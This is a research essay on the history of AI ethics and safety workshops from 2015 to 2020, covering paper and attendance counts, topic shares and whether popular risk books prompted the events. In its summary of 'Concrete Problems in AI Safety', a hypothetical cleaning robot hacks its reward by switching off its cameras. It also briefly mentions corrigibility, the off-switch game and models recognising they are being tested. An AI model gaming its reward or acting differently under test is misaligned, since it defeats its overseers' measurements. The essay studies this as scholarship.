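Only two of the 17 events in the first table below have a published attendance figure that is easy to find. *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018), a retrospective on the first AIES, reports "a sold out registration of over 300 people". Some of those people may not have attended, and others may have wanted to come but found the conference full. Krakovna gives a rough estimate of 100 people for ICLR's Safe Machine Learning workshop in 2019.

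The conferences may hold better figures. IJCAI (2019) asked people proposing workshops to list related workshops from the past few years and, if available, the number of papers submitted and accepted and the approximate attendance. Organisers who hoped to return the next year therefore had a reason to count their audience, even if they never published the number.

Other evidence about audiences is indirect. Nearly 4,000 people attended NIPS in 2015, and Krakovna found several popular workshops standing room only, but she gives no number for the symposium on societal impact. Dividing the conference's attendance evenly among the three parallel symposia would give nearly 1,300 people each, but many people probably went to none, so this is a poor estimate of the real number. ICML put the 2016 reliability workshop in the Empire room of a Marriott hotel, but the room's capacity would only show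 how many people could have come.

The best guide to SafeAI's attendance is another workshop at the same conference. According to *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference* (Barash, Castillo-Effen and colleagues, 2019), a workshop on dialogue systems accepted 35 papers and had about 80 people registered in advance, with more joining on the day. The ICLR workshop also had 35 papers and drew about the same number of people. SafeAI had 22 papers that year, so it may well have drawn fewer than 100 people, though two workshops are a weak basis for this estimate.

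### The figures

Paper counts are much better documented than attendance, because most organisers published a programme or proceedings. For AAAI's 2016 workshop, the table combines the provisional schedule with RankDBLP (2016), a copy of the dblp bibliography's data. The paper counts for the first two AIES meetings come from AIES (2019), the foreword and acceptance figures published with the 2019 proceedings. DBLP's *AIES 2020* (2020) lists the keynote talks for the third meeting.

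| Event | Submitted | Presented or published | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI workshop, January 2015 | none found | 14 papers | none found | dblp |
| NIPS symposium, December 2015 | not applicable | 5 talks, 3 panels | none found | symposium timetable |
| AAAI workshop, February 2016 | none found | 13 papers scheduled, 11 published; 13 further talks | none found | Future of Life Institute; RankDBLP |
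| Reliable Machine Learning, ICML, June 2016 | none found | none found | none found | |
| IJCAI ethics workshop, July 2016 | none found | 11 talks | none found | University of Oxford |
| Reliable Machine Learning, NIPS, December 2016 | none found | 29 papers | none found | CSER |
| AAAI workshop, February 2017 | none found | 10 contributed talks, 1 invited | none found | workshop programme |
| Reliable Machine Learning, ICML, August 2017 | none found | none found | none found | |
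| Aligned AI, NIPS, December 2017 | none found | none found | none found | |
| AIES, February 2018 | 162 | 61 papers | over 300 registered | AIES; *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* |
| SafeAI, AAAI, January 2019 | 33 | 12 papers, 10 posters, 5 invited talks | none found | Barash and colleagues |
| AIES, January 2019 | none found | 34 talks, 35 posters | none found | AIES |
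| Safe Machine Learning, ICLR, May 2019 | none found | 35 papers | around 100 | Krakovna |
| AISafety, IJCAI, August 2019 | none found | 13 papers, 7 posters, 1 invited talk | none found | dblp |
| SafeAI, AAAI, February 2020 | 45 | 13 papers, 2 talks, 15 posters | none found | Bang and colleagues |
| AIES, February 2020 | none found | 5 keynote talks; papers not counted | none found | DBLP |
| AISafety, IJCAI, 2020 (online) | none found | 11 papers, 5 posters | none found | dblp |

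The figures are least complete for the machine learning workshops. Only one of the four that Jacob Steinhardt helped to organise, the one in Barcelona, has a paper count, and that count comes from a sponsor. The figures therefore don't show whether the reliability workshops grew, or whether Aligned AI attracted more papers than they did.

### What counts as a paper?

Sources can differ on how many papers a workshop had. The schedule for AAAI's 2016 workshop lists 13 submitted papers, but the published collection has 11. The collection does not include Joanna Bryson's paper on whether AI systems deserve moral consideration or Toby Walsh's on the singularity. FLI's grant holders also gave 13 talks that afternoon, and counting these talks as papers would double the workshop's apparent size to 26.

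Three sources give the same total of 22 for SafeAI in 2019, but they categorize the contributions differently. CSER reported 22 papers. Barash and colleagues give figures of 12 papers and 10 posters. The proceedings, as listed by dblp, contain 12 papers, nine posters and an invited paper by Peter Eckersley.

Barash and colleagues also report an acceptance rate of 39 per cent, but 12 out of 33 is 36 per cent. Thirteen out of 33 would be 39 per cent, so the organisers may have included Eckersley's paper in the rate but not in the count of 12.

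Acceptance rates are hard to compare for a similar reason. In 2020 SafeAI accepted 29 per cent of its submissions as full papers, not far from the 21 per cent accepted for AAAI's main track. But it accepted many others as posters or talks, bringing the total to 67 per cent. AIES accepted 38 per cent in 2018. That figure evidently includes posters, since the conference accepted 61 papers but had room for only 32 talks. Counting posters and talks, AIES was therefore considerably more selective than SafeAI.

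The number of full papers is also a poor measure of interest, because a one-day workshop can fit in only so many. For example, Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021) report in *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* that SafeAI's third meeting had 44 submissions and 13 full papers, each with a ten-minute talk followed by a debate.

| SafeAI | Submissions | Full papers | Accepted in any form |
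|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 33 | 12 | 22 (67%) |
| 2020 | 45 | 13 | 30 (67%) |
| 2021 | 44 | 13 | 25 (57%) |

Submissions rose by more than a third in the second year and then levelled off, while the number of full papers hardly changed. For most of the other events, only the accepted papers are known, so growing interest could have gone unrecorded.

### How much of it was about long-term safety?

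Krakovna's report on the ICLR workshop is unusual in sorting all 35 accepted papers by subject. Five (14 per cent) were on long-term safety or value alignment. The other 30 were on near-term problems: 14 on adversarial examples (40 per cent of all the papers), five on interpretability, three on safe reinforcement learning, three on other kinds of robustness, two on fairness, two on verification and one on privacy.

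The boundary between the categories is uncertain, though. In one of the five long-term papers, Kenton and colleagues tested whether programs trained in a few simple simulated worlds would avoid catastrophes in new ones. Krakovna could reasonably have put it with the three papers on safe reinforcement learning, which would leave four long-term papers, or 11 per cent. Counting those three papers as long-term instead would make eight, or 23 per cent.

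Nobody sorted the 14 papers from AAAI's 2015 workshop, but their titles and authors make a rough classification possible. Suppose a paper counts as long-term if it is about machines much more capable than those of its time, or about giving a machine the goals people want it to have and keeping it open to correction. Papers about moral rules for existing robots don't count. Five papers then qualify:

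- Stuart Armstrong's on how a machine that learns values might be motivated to learn the wrong ones;
- Bill Hibbard's on machines that corrupt the source of their own reward;
- *Corrigibility*, by Nate Soares and colleagues;
- Kaj Sotala's on teaching concepts to a machine so that it behaves safely;
- Max Tegmark's on whether "friendly" AI makes sense in terms of physics.

That is 36 per cent. Miles Brundage's paper on the future of work is borderline, and including it would raise the share to 43 per cent. With only 14 papers, each such decision changes the share by seven percentage points.

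Five of the 14 papers (36 per cent) were about long-term safety, but only seven of the 43 authors (16 per cent) wrote them. Four of the five had a single author, while a paper on ethical conflicts between machines had 19. If the number of authors is any guide to who attended, long-term researchers made up a smaller share of the people at the workshop than of the papers.

The next table applies the same rule to the other events whose papers are known. The lower number counts only clear cases, and the higher one includes borderline ones. For ICLR, the range comes from moving papers between Krakovna's categories. For NIPS, the figure is a minimum, based on the three papers that Krakovna picked out at the time as relevant to the long term. The last column shows how many titles contain "AGI" or a form of the word "align".

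| Event | Papers | Long-term or value alignment | Share | "AGI" or "align" in title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI workshop, 2015 | 14 | 5–6 | 36–43% | 0 |
| AAAI workshop, 2016 | 13 | 6–8 | 46–62% | 0 |
| Reliable Machine Learning, NIPS 2016 | 29 | at least 3 | at least 10% | not known |
| SafeAI, 2019 | 22 | 4–7 | 18–32% | 2 |
| Safe Machine Learning, ICLR 2019 | 35 | 4–8 | 11–23% | 0 of Krakovna's 5 |
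| AISafety, 2019 | 21 | 7–9 | 33–43% | 3 |
| AISafety, 2020 | 16 | 2–3 | 13–19% | 1 |

Some borderline papers could easily be classified either way. Walsh's 2016 paper, for example, was about superhuman machines but argued that a runaway process would not produce them. At SafeAI, Vahid Behzadan, Roman Yampolskiy and Arslan Munir wrote about addictive behaviour in learning programs, which resembles a machine tampering with its own reward but can also occur in simple systems.

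The share of papers on long-term safety did not fall steadily. It was about the same at the Macao workshop in 2019 as at the Austin workshop in 2015, and it was low mainly at workshops with many papers on robustness. No event in the table is known to have had more than nine long-term papers, however many it had in total. ICLR's workshop had two and a half times as many papers as the one in Austin, but about the same number on long-term safety.

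A small group of authors would explain this, and the same names do recur in the lists of papers. Sotala had a long-term paper at each of the two AAAI workshops. Armstrong was an author of two of the five in Austin, and Krakovna and Shane Legg were each an author of two in Macao. Rachel Freedman wrote or co-wrote both of the clear cases at AISafety in 2020. Adding up the papers from all these events would therefore overstate how many people were working on the subject.

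### The trouble with counting words

Searching titles for particular words can be a poor way to measure how a subject has grown, as the last column of the table shows for value alignment, though it is quick and may be the only practical way with thousands of papers. The search finds nothing in 2015 or 2016, when the share of long-term papers was highest, because hardly anyone was yet using "alignment" in a title. It misses *Corrigibility*, one of the best-known papers on the subject, and all five papers that Krakovna classed as long-term at ICLR. Anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that the subject first appeared at these workshops in 2019.

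The 2019 AIES list *Accepted papers (oral presentation + poster)* has 69 titles, and 18 of them (26 per cent) contain some form of "fair", "bias" or "discrimination". Two titles contain "alignment", both by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, and none contains "safe" or "safety".

The search for fairness papers wrongly includes one by Addison and colleagues, which is about people's racial bias towards robots, not unfair software. It also misses one by Daniel McNamara on equalised odds, a standard measure of whether a program makes errors at the same rate for different groups. Mistakes like these make little difference to a total of 18, especially as they partly cancel out.

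The choice of search words matters a great deal for alignment because the count is only two papers. Searching for "aligned" as well would raise it to three by adding a paper on "ethically aligned" scheduling of people's work, but would still miss Sky Croeser and Eckersley's paper on applying theories of parenting to AI design. A search for "risk" would find only a paper about predicting heart disease. Word counts are therefore reasonably good evidence that fairness was a large subject at AIES, but poor evidence of how much work there was on value alignment.

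### How large were the events compared with the conferences?

The events in the first table had about 330 known papers, talks and posters, not counting keynotes and the talks by FLI's grant holders. The first two meetings of AIES account for 130 of them. AAAI accepted 1,591 papers for its main track in 2020 alone, nearly five times the known total for all these events over six years.

In 2015, AAAI's main track had 539 papers, and its ethics workshop had 2.6 papers for every 100 of those. In 2020, AAAI's safety workshop, SafeAI, had 30 papers, talks and posters, or 1.9 for every 100 main-track papers, and 0.8 if only full papers count. SafeAI was larger than the ethics workshop had been, but smaller relative to the conference.

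The ratios of workshop papers to main-track papers look better at the machine learning conferences. The 29 papers in Barcelona equal 7 per cent of the 403 that NIPS had accepted for its main track the year before. ICML's main track was smaller, with 322 papers in 2016, according to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2016 Venue Overview*. If that summer's reliability workshop had also had 29 papers, they would have equalled 9 per cent of that total.

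But almost any workshop looks large by this measure. If each of the 38 workshops at NIPS in 2015 had presented 29 papers, they would have had 1,102 between them, far more than the main track. Other workshops are a better comparison, and SafeAI did well against them. It received 33 submissions in 2019, when AAAI's workshop on games and simulations reviewed 20. In 2020 it received 45, while a workshop on AI in internet-connected devices received 24. Bang and colleagues also describe a workshop on AI in team sports that had ten presentations, a third of SafeAI's number. By then, safety was evidently an ordinary, fairly popular subject for an AAAI workshop.

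Comparisons that leave out AIES also miss most of the growth. When AAAI met in Honolulu in January 2019, AIES had 69 papers and SafeAI had 22. That made 91 papers on ethics and safety in one city in the same week, six and a half times the 14 in Austin four years earlier. AAAI's main track grew only about threefold between 2015 and 2020.

Most of that growth was in subjects such as fairness, law and explanation. By the rule used above, Austin had five or six long-term papers, and SafeAI had between four and seven in Honolulu. AIES had the two with "alignment" in their titles and, on a generous count, perhaps four others, such as one by Han and colleagues on competition between AI developers. The total for Honolulu is therefore between six and 13. The number of papers on long-term safety may have doubled in four years, but it probably grew no faster than AAAI itself, while the number on the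 ethics of existing systems grew much faster.

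## Did the risk books bring the workshops about?

The deadline for proposing AAAI's first ethics workshop fell a month before *Superintelligence* came out on 3 July 2014. People understandably connect the two because the workshop took place less than seven months after the book's publication. Bostrom's book probably contributed to some later events, mainly through publicity and Elon Musk's money. The evidence for the other four books is weak or missing, and two of their authors were taking part in the workshops years before their books came out.

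### When the authors spoke

The table lists the authors' known appearances at the four conferences. Five of the eight came before the author's own book.

| Date | Author | Event | Contribution | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Tegmark | AAAI workshop | paper on "friendly" AI and physics | 31 months before *Life 3.0* |
| July 2015 | Russell | IJCAI | panel on who should speak for AI | over 4 years before *Human Compatible* |
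| December 2015 | Bostrom | NIPS symposium | talk and panel | 17 months after *Superintelligence* |
| February 2016 | Tegmark | AAAI workshop | reply to Walsh; introduction to FLI's grants | 18 months before *Life 3.0* |
| February 2016 | Russell | AAAI workshop | co-editor; talk on value alignment scheduled | 44 months before *Human Compatible* |
| February 2017 | Russell | AAAI workshop | co-author of a talk on the off switch; panel | 32 months before *Human Compatible* |
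| July 2018 | Tegmark | IJCAI | talk on understandable AI | 11 months after *Life 3.0* |
| February 2020 | Russell | AAAI | invited talk | 4 months after *Human Compatible* |

Russell may not have given the 2016 talk, since Conn doesn't name him among the speakers. The Future of Life Institute's provisional schedule had Tegmark and Richard Mallah opening the afternoon by explaining the history and importance of the institute's grants. Tegmark was there as a funder and had no book to promote.

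An attendee's notes, *Impressions and Links from IJCAI, ECAI 2018* (2018), summarise Tegmark's talk in Stockholm. Tegmark argued that people will find it hard to trust or steer AI systems they don't understand, and then discussed why neural networks work so well when they can approximate only a tiny fraction of all possible mathematical functions. Tegmark's answer was that simple laws govern the universe, so networks only need to approximate a tiny subset of those functions. Tegmark also mentioned FLI's research programme, but the notes on the talk don't mention *Life 3.0*.

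Russell's 2020 talk, "How Not to Destroy the World with AI", was part of AAAI's main programme. In the published abstract, he wrote that some mainstream researchers dismissed the danger. He said he would argue that the danger was real, and that researchers could solve the technical part of the problem by redefining AI in terms of provable benefit to people.

Russell and Woodson (2020) went over the argument in an interview recorded the same day. Researchers usually build a machine to pursue whatever objective they give it, an approach Russell calls the standard model. He thought this had caused little trouble because the machines were not very intelligent and mostly stayed in the laboratory. A chess program, for instance, would not try to bribe the referee, but a more capable machine might. Russell's proposed solution, a machine that is uncertain about its objective, had already been the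 subject of the off-switch talk at AAAI's 2017 workshop.

No talk by Toby Ord or Brian Christian at the four conferences is known. Neither was an invited speaker at AAAI in 2020.

### Which came first, the book or the proposal?

For a book to bring about a workshop, somebody has to read or hear about it, decide to propose a workshop because of it, and meet the conference's deadline. The workshop also has to be one that nobody would have held without the book, or at least not so soon. Dates can't establish this last condition, but they can sometimes rule a book out as a cause.

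The dates nearly rule out the publication of *Superintelligence* as a cause of the Austin workshop. In *Workshops at the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, published in May, Wong (2014) asked for proposals by 1 June and promised decisions by 1 July, two days before the book came out in Britain.

The call also suggests other reasons for the workshop. The workshop chairs, Weng-Keen Wong and Daniel Lowd, particularly wanted interdisciplinary proposals, with organisers or participants from outside AI. They ruled out topics that already had regular meetings. They planned for 25 to 65 people at each workshop, so a subject didn't need a large following. A workshop on ethics fitted these criteria well.

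The dates are not conclusive, because Walsh's proposal is not public and conferences sometimes extend their deadlines. Bostrom's ideas had also been circulating for years before *Superintelligence*, which was not his first attempt to interest academics in the subject. In December 2012 he and a colleague organised a conference at Oxford on the risks of general AI, according to *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, an editorial introducing its papers. The helpers included Ord, Stuart Armstrong, who later wrote or co-wrote two of the Austin papers, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who later organised SafeAI. Bostrom's arguments could therefore have led somebody to propose a workshop in May 2014 even without the book.

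Walsh's own writing doesn't suggest that Bostrom was the inspiration. *Artificial Intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* (Walsh, 2015), published nine days before the workshop, discussed warnings by Stephen Hawking and Musk but didn't mention *Superintelligence*. Walsh thought that AI able to threaten society was probably "still some way off", and joked that researchers had been predicting it in 30 or 40 years for the last 30 or 40 years. He considered autonomous weapons and the future of work more urgent, and said the workshop would discuss them. An article from January 2015 can't prove what Walsh was thinking the previous May, but he would probably have mentioned the book if it had inspired him.

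The book was more likely to affect the papers, which authors could submit until 14 October. In its announcement of *Corrigibility*, dated 18 October, MIRI says that the workshop had accepted the paper, though organisers were not due to notify authors until 14 November. The organisers may have decided early, or MIRI may have added the sentence later, as it did with a link to the slides. *Corrigibility* takes some vocabulary from Bostrom, but its central problem does not come from him.

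Most of the other papers had even less to do with the book. The University of Liverpool speaker saw two main themes in the workshop, how a machine should handle moral dilemmas and how to design one that takes ethics into account. The railway dilemma that many speakers used came from a 1967 article by the philosopher Philippa Foot. Two of the titles in AAAI's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* concern whether a machine may lie to persuade someone and whether it may hide information.

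If *Superintelligence* had quickly inspired people to propose workshops, the first ones should have taken place in the summer of 2015. IJCAI accepted proposals for that year until mid-November 2014, and the deadline in ICML's *Call for Workshops* was the end of February 2015.

| Conference | Proposals due | Workshops began | Months between | Known workshop on ethics or safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
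| AAAI 2015 | 1 June 2014 | 25 January 2015 | 7.8 | AI and ethics |
| IJCAI 2015 | 15 November 2014 | 25 July 2015 | 8.3 | none |
| ICML 2015 | 27 February 2015 | 10 July 2015 | 4.4 | fairness |
| IJCAI 2016 | 3 November 2015 | 9 July 2016 | 8.2 | Ethics for Artificial Intelligence |
| ICML 2016 | 12 February 2016 | 23 June 2016 | 4.3 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild |

The fairness workshop had already met at NIPS in 2014 and wasn't about the dangers Bostrom described. There is no sign that anyone proposed a workshop on those dangers and the chairs rejected it, though this may have happened. Bostrom's book could have influenced the 2016 workshops at IJCAI and ICML, since their deadlines fell 16 and 19 months after it came out.

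### Do new events follow the books?

Another test of the claim is to compare the time between each book and the next new event with what chance would produce. Ten new events or series began between January 2015 and December 2019, including the ICLR workshop and the NeurIPS workshop on safety and robustness in decision-making. The nine gaps between successive starts ranged from 16 days to 17 months.

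Suppose somebody picks a date in this period at random. The date is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, and the average wait from within a gap is half its length. If the gaps are *g₁* to *g₉*, the average wait is

*(g₁² + g₂² + … + g₉²) / 2(g₁ + g₂ + … + g₉)*

which is about 5.3 months.

| Book | Next new event | Wait in months | Random dates with a wait no longer than this |
|---|---|---|---|
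| *Superintelligence* | AAAI ethics workshop, January 2015 | 6.8 | 68% |
| *Life 3.0* | Aligned AI, December 2017 | 3.4 | 43% |
| *Human Compatible* | Safety and Robustness in Decision-making, December 2019 | 2.2 | 30% |

None of these waits is unusual. The average for the three books is 4.1 months, a little shorter than chance would suggest, but three books are too few for the difference to mean anything. The comparison also slightly understates the case for *Superintelligence*, which came out before the period began, because a book published just before the first event of its kind suggests influence more strongly than one published before the sixth. But the deadline for that first event had already passed when the book came out.

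Counting repeat meetings makes the waits between books and events even less informative. Consecutive events were always less than a year apart, so a book on any subject published from 2015 to 2019 would have come out less than a year before one of them.

The timing of *Life 3.0* and *Human Compatible* is evidence against either book having caused the next event after it. Both events came less than 4.3 months after the books, which is the shortest notice in the table of deadlines. NeurIPS may have required less notice than ICML, but organisers still needed time to find speakers and review papers. AIES first met five months after *Life 3.0*, but ACM SIGAI had announced it on 20 September 2017, only 22 days after the book came out, and two scientific societies are unlikely to have agreed on a joint conference that quickly.

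Excluding events already under way, the first new event after *Superintelligence* was the NIPS symposium, and the first after *Life 3.0* was SafeAI. Each came about 17 months after the book, long enough for something else to have prompted the organisers.

A book may also have a slower effect, by attracting students who submit their first papers years later. These tests couldn't detect that effect. But it should have increased the number of papers on long-term safety, and no event through July 2020 is known to have had more than nine such papers.

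### The open letter of January 2015

In January 2015, FLI brought researchers together in Puerto Rico to discuss the future of AI, and an open letter followed. AI Magazine printed it with the research priorities that Russell and colleagues drafted with advice from attendees. The letter argues that even small improvements in AI had become worth large sums, which would attract more investment and lead to further improvements. Until then, researchers had mostly worked on techniques that could serve any purpose. The letter recommends more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", which it sums up as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

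The letter mentions AAAI's 2008–09 panel as an earlier effort with similar motives, but it doesn't mention Bostrom's book or superintelligence. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time the magazine went to press, and the total later passed 8,000.

The list of early signatories printed with the letter begins with Russell and includes at least 13 of the 45 people who organised the events. Michael Osborne, Murray Shanahan and Adrian Weller, who organised the NIPS symposium, all signed. So did Walsh, Michael Wooldridge, Francesca Rossi, Thomas Dietterich and Jacob Steinhardt. Of the five risk-book authors, all but Christian are also on the list.

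The letter came too late to have prompted the Austin workshop, since Walsh wrote on 16 January that researchers had just signed it. It more plausibly influenced later events. Steinhardt's call for the 2016 ICML workshop used the letter's phrase "robust and beneficial", and three of that workshop's six organisers had been early signatories. This is a more direct connection than any known between a risk book and a call for papers.

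But the signatures may only show who was already interested. The letter was also mild enough for people who disagreed with one another to sign. Yann LeCun signed it, for example, and in Montreal that December he was still sceptical about human-level AI. The letter probably helped people find one another and made it more respectable to propose a workshop, which would have helped even organisers who had their own reasons for holding one.

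The letter isn't entirely independent of *Superintelligence*. Bostrom and Musk both signed it, and the attention the book had received may have helped FLI attract well-known people. If Musk funded FLI's grants partly because of the book, the book also helped bring about the grant holders' talks in Phoenix.

### Progress in machine learning

The simplest rival explanation is that AI had started to work. Woodson asked Russell whether the growth in papers and discussion came from changes in technology or in society, and Russell replied, "I think it's primarily the technology." Although he was talking about AI as a whole, not safety workshops in particular, his answer is notable because he had published a risk book four months earlier.

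If the books were mainly responsible, papers on long-term safety should have increased fastest, because most of the books are about that. If progress in AI was mainly responsible, researchers should have become more interested in all the effects of AI, especially those of systems already in use. At AAAI's meetings between 2015 and 2019, papers on fairness, law and explanation increased much faster than papers on controlling very capable machines, which fits the second explanation better.

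Progress in AI doesn't explain why Walsh proposed a workshop in 2014 and not a year earlier, or why a few researchers chose value alignment when most chose fairness or robustness. But it may also explain some of the books' success, because readers whose phones could now recognize speech had more reason to take Bostrom seriously. The books and the workshops could therefore have become popular together even if neither affected the other.

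### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Progress was also the stated reason for the best-known technical paper on safety in these years. In June 2016 Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, pointed to rapid advances in computer vision, video games, self-driving cars and the board game Go. They wanted to find problems that researchers could already study with experiments, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

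- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer.
- **Reward hacking.** Its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it switches off its cameras.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and it can't ask people about every object.
- **Safe exploration.** It should try out different ways of mopping, but must never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
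- **Distributional shift.** Habits it learned in an office could be dangerous in a factory.

In the first two cases, the designers have given the robot the wrong objective. In the third, they know what they want, but checking it every time would be impractical. In the last two, the objective is right, but the robot does harm while it is learning or because its training didn't prepare it for its surroundings.

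Their discussion of side effects shows how quickly a simple solution can fail. Nobody can list everything a robot shouldn't break, so the designers might penalise it for any change to the room. If *s₀* is the state of the room at the start, *s* its present state, and *d* a measure of the difference between them, the penalty is

*d(s, s₀)*

But then the robot has a reason to undo changes that other people make. If someone moves a chair, the robot may put it back.

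A better method is to compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box could hurt somebody. Krakovna and her co-authors were still working on this kind of comparison when they presented their paper at the Macao workshop in 2019.

Amodei and colleagues also considered limiting the robot's influence. One existing measure, called empowerment, counts how much information a machine's actions can pass on to its surroundings. A button with two settings, pressed and not pressed, counts as

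*log₂ 2 = 1 bit*

even if it cuts off the electricity to a million homes. A penalty on empowerment would therefore treat this button as almost harmless. It might also lead the robot to smash a vase so that it would no longer have the option of smashing it later.

None of this requires a superintelligent machine. Amodei and colleagues deliberately avoided the subject because they thought invoking such extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

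The paper didn't bring about the ICML workshop that met the same month, because the workshop was already being planned months earlier. ICML took proposals until 12 February 2016 and promised decisions by 18 March. Steinhardt sent out the call for papers on 5 April, with a deadline of 1 May. Steinhardt also co-wrote the paper, so the two probably grew out of the same interests.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" may well have influenced later workshops. The 2017 call for Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild included reward hacking, which neither of the 2016 calls mentioned. The organisers could have got the idea elsewhere, and Steinhardt, who had co-written the paper, would have known about the subject already. But the paper gave researchers a shared list of problems and some first experiments to try, which made it more useful than a popular book to anyone deciding what to submit to a workshop.

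### Workshops as a response to publicity

Bostrom's book could also have led to workshops by provoking people who disagreed with it. Neil Lawrence's account of the NIPS symposium is some evidence for this, and there is similar evidence about IJCAI.

In July 2015 Michael Wooldridge chaired a discussion at IJCAI on who should speak for the field, with Russell and Rossi on the panel. Opinions ranged from the view that scientific societies should issue press releases to the view that no one could speak for all AI researchers. *Who Speaks for AI?* (Eaton, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), published that December, collected responses from some of the panellists and other leading researchers.

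Wooldridge wrote that he was used to silly stories about AI and normally joked about them over coffee, but now public figures with excellent scientific reputations were saying that AI threatened humanity's existence. He didn't think the threat was imminent. He worried that the debate was going on without the people who knew what AI could do, and complained that "the silence has been deafening" from their professional societies.

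IJCAI accepted workshop proposals for 2016 until 3 November 2015, a little over three months after the panel. Wooldridge helped organise the 2016 ethics workshop, and its announcement included the same complaint, but he doesn't say that the panel led to the workshop. None of the risk books' authors is listed as a speaker on the University of Oxford's programme.

Dietterich, then AAAI's president, gave another reason for holding such meetings. He thought that when members disagreed about something important, such as military uses of AI, AAAI had a responsibility to organise debates and workshops to help them understand the issue. By that reasoning, a scientific society might welcome a workshop even if its leaders had no settled view on the subject. AAAI had also just formed an ethics committee.

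It is hard to say how much of the publicity was due to Bostrom. Wooldridge doesn't mention his book, and his description of public figures with scientific credentials fits Hawking better than Bostrom, who is a philosopher. Charles Isbell and Michael Littman blamed Hollywood for alarming people about killer machines. Barbara Grosz pointed out that some AI researchers had been worrying about the field's effects on jobs since at least the 1970s. Bostrom's book was one source of alarm among several, although Musk's recommendation extended its influence beyond the people who read it.

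If the publicity led to these meetings, it did so partly by annoying researchers. That still counts as an effect of the book, but it doesn't mean Bostrom had persuaded them.

### The evidence for each book

The books also took ideas from research and workshops. The table roughly grades the evidence for influence in each direction.

| Book | Evidence that it helped bring about an event | Evidence that earlier events or their research fed into it |
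|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | moderate, mostly indirect | some |
| *Life 3.0* | weak | moderate |
| *Human Compatible* | weak | strong |
| *The Precipice* | none found | weak |
| *The Alignment Problem* | none, and almost certainly too late | moderate |

The case that *Superintelligence* helped bring about these events is strongest for the NIPS symposium, because of Lawrence's account. It is also reasonable for the 2016 workshops at AAAI and IJCAI, which FLI helped fund, though nobody knows whether Musk would have given that money without reading Bostrom. The case is weak for the Austin workshop. A copy of Walsh's proposal, or a statement from Walsh about what prompted it, would be better evidence than any comparison of dates. The book came out of an academic discussion that had produced at least one conference, in Oxford, before any of these workshops.

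**Life 3.0.** Tegmark had a large influence on the workshops as a co-founder of FLI, rather than through the book. FLI awarded its first grants two years before the book came out. By then Tegmark had also contributed to two AAAI workshops and helped draft the research priorities. This work probably influenced the book, which is about which future with AI people should choose. SafeAI's organisers could have read the book before they started the workshop, but they had their own reasons for starting it, including the difficulty of certifying machines that learn.

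The evidence that research led to *Human Compatible* is much better than the evidence that the book led to workshops. Russell's group presented the off-switch game at AAAI's 2017 workshop, and the book's main proposal is the same idea written for a wider public. The book may have helped Russell get invited to speak at AAAI in 2020, and his biography in the programme mentions it. But he had also co-written the field's standard textbook and already received an AAAI teaching award, so the conference had other reasons to invite him. The invitation also didn't mean that AAAI would do what he wanted. Russell told Woodson that he and other opponents of autonomous weapons had been trying for years, without success, to get AAAI to take a position on these weapons.

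Ord's *The Precipice* came out in March 2020, after that year's SafeAI and AIES meetings. The AISafety workshop planned for July was the second in its series, and its proposal was probably due before the book appeared, since IJCAI usually took proposals about eight months ahead. Ord had a small part in the earlier history, as a helper at the Oxford conference and an early signatory of the open letter, but neither depended on the book.

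Christian's *The Alignment Problem* appeared on 6 October 2020, so only that December's NeurIPS workshops came after it. If the 2020 timetable resembled the one for 2015, when workshops had to stop taking papers by 10 October, the conference had chosen its workshops well before the book came out. The workshops more plausibly influenced the book, because Christian wrote about researchers' attempts to deal with bias and control, and many of those researchers had presented their work at the workshops by 2020.

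## Did the workshops bring safety into the main conference programmes?

After five years of workshops, safety was still almost absent from the main tracks. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified the main-track papers of ten conferences, including AAAI, ICML and NeurIPS, and found 34 on safety in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of the total. In 2025 there were 1,282, or 6.4 per cent. Most of the growth came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so language models explain it better than the workshops do. The workshops more plausibly contributed some of the ideas and people that later reached the main programmes.

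### What became of the papers

"The Off-Switch Game" went further than most workshop papers, moving from AAAI's 2017 workshop to IJCAI the same year. A successor, "The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game", co-authored by Russell, appeared in AAAI's special track on alignment (AAAI, 2025). But the original paper had been public since 2016, so the workshop gave it an audience but did not prompt it.

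Vincent Conitzer also continued his research on using people's moral judgments to train programs. "Moral Change or Noise?", which he wrote with six co-authors, appeared in the next alignment track (AAAI, 2026) and deals with people whose judgments change over time.

MIRI's *Corrigibility* contributed a term to AAAI's call for papers for its February 2027 conference, which lists "Corrigibility and Controllability" as a keyword for alignment papers (AAAI, 2026). Some work on corrigibility still appears at workshops. Aran Nayebi's was at a workshop in January 2026, while another of Nayebi's papers, on the limits of aligning people and machines, was in the alignment track.

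Some of the most influential work did not need a workshop to reach the main programme. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* was in the main programme of NIPS in 2016. Paul Christiano spoke about learning from human feedback at Aligned AI in December 2017, and the paper on that method was in the main programme of the same conference. Reviewers in those years would therefore accept alignment papers if they liked the machine learning in them.

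### What became of the people

Dylan Hadfield-Menell helped run three of the machine learning workshops and now co-chairs AAAI's alignment track. In 2017 he and his colleagues asked for work on meaningful oversight, learning preferences, robustness to hostile data and transparency to human inspection. The track's 2027 call for papers includes all four, along with subjects that hardly existed in 2017, such as supervising AI systems that do AI research and testing a model that recognises it is being tested.

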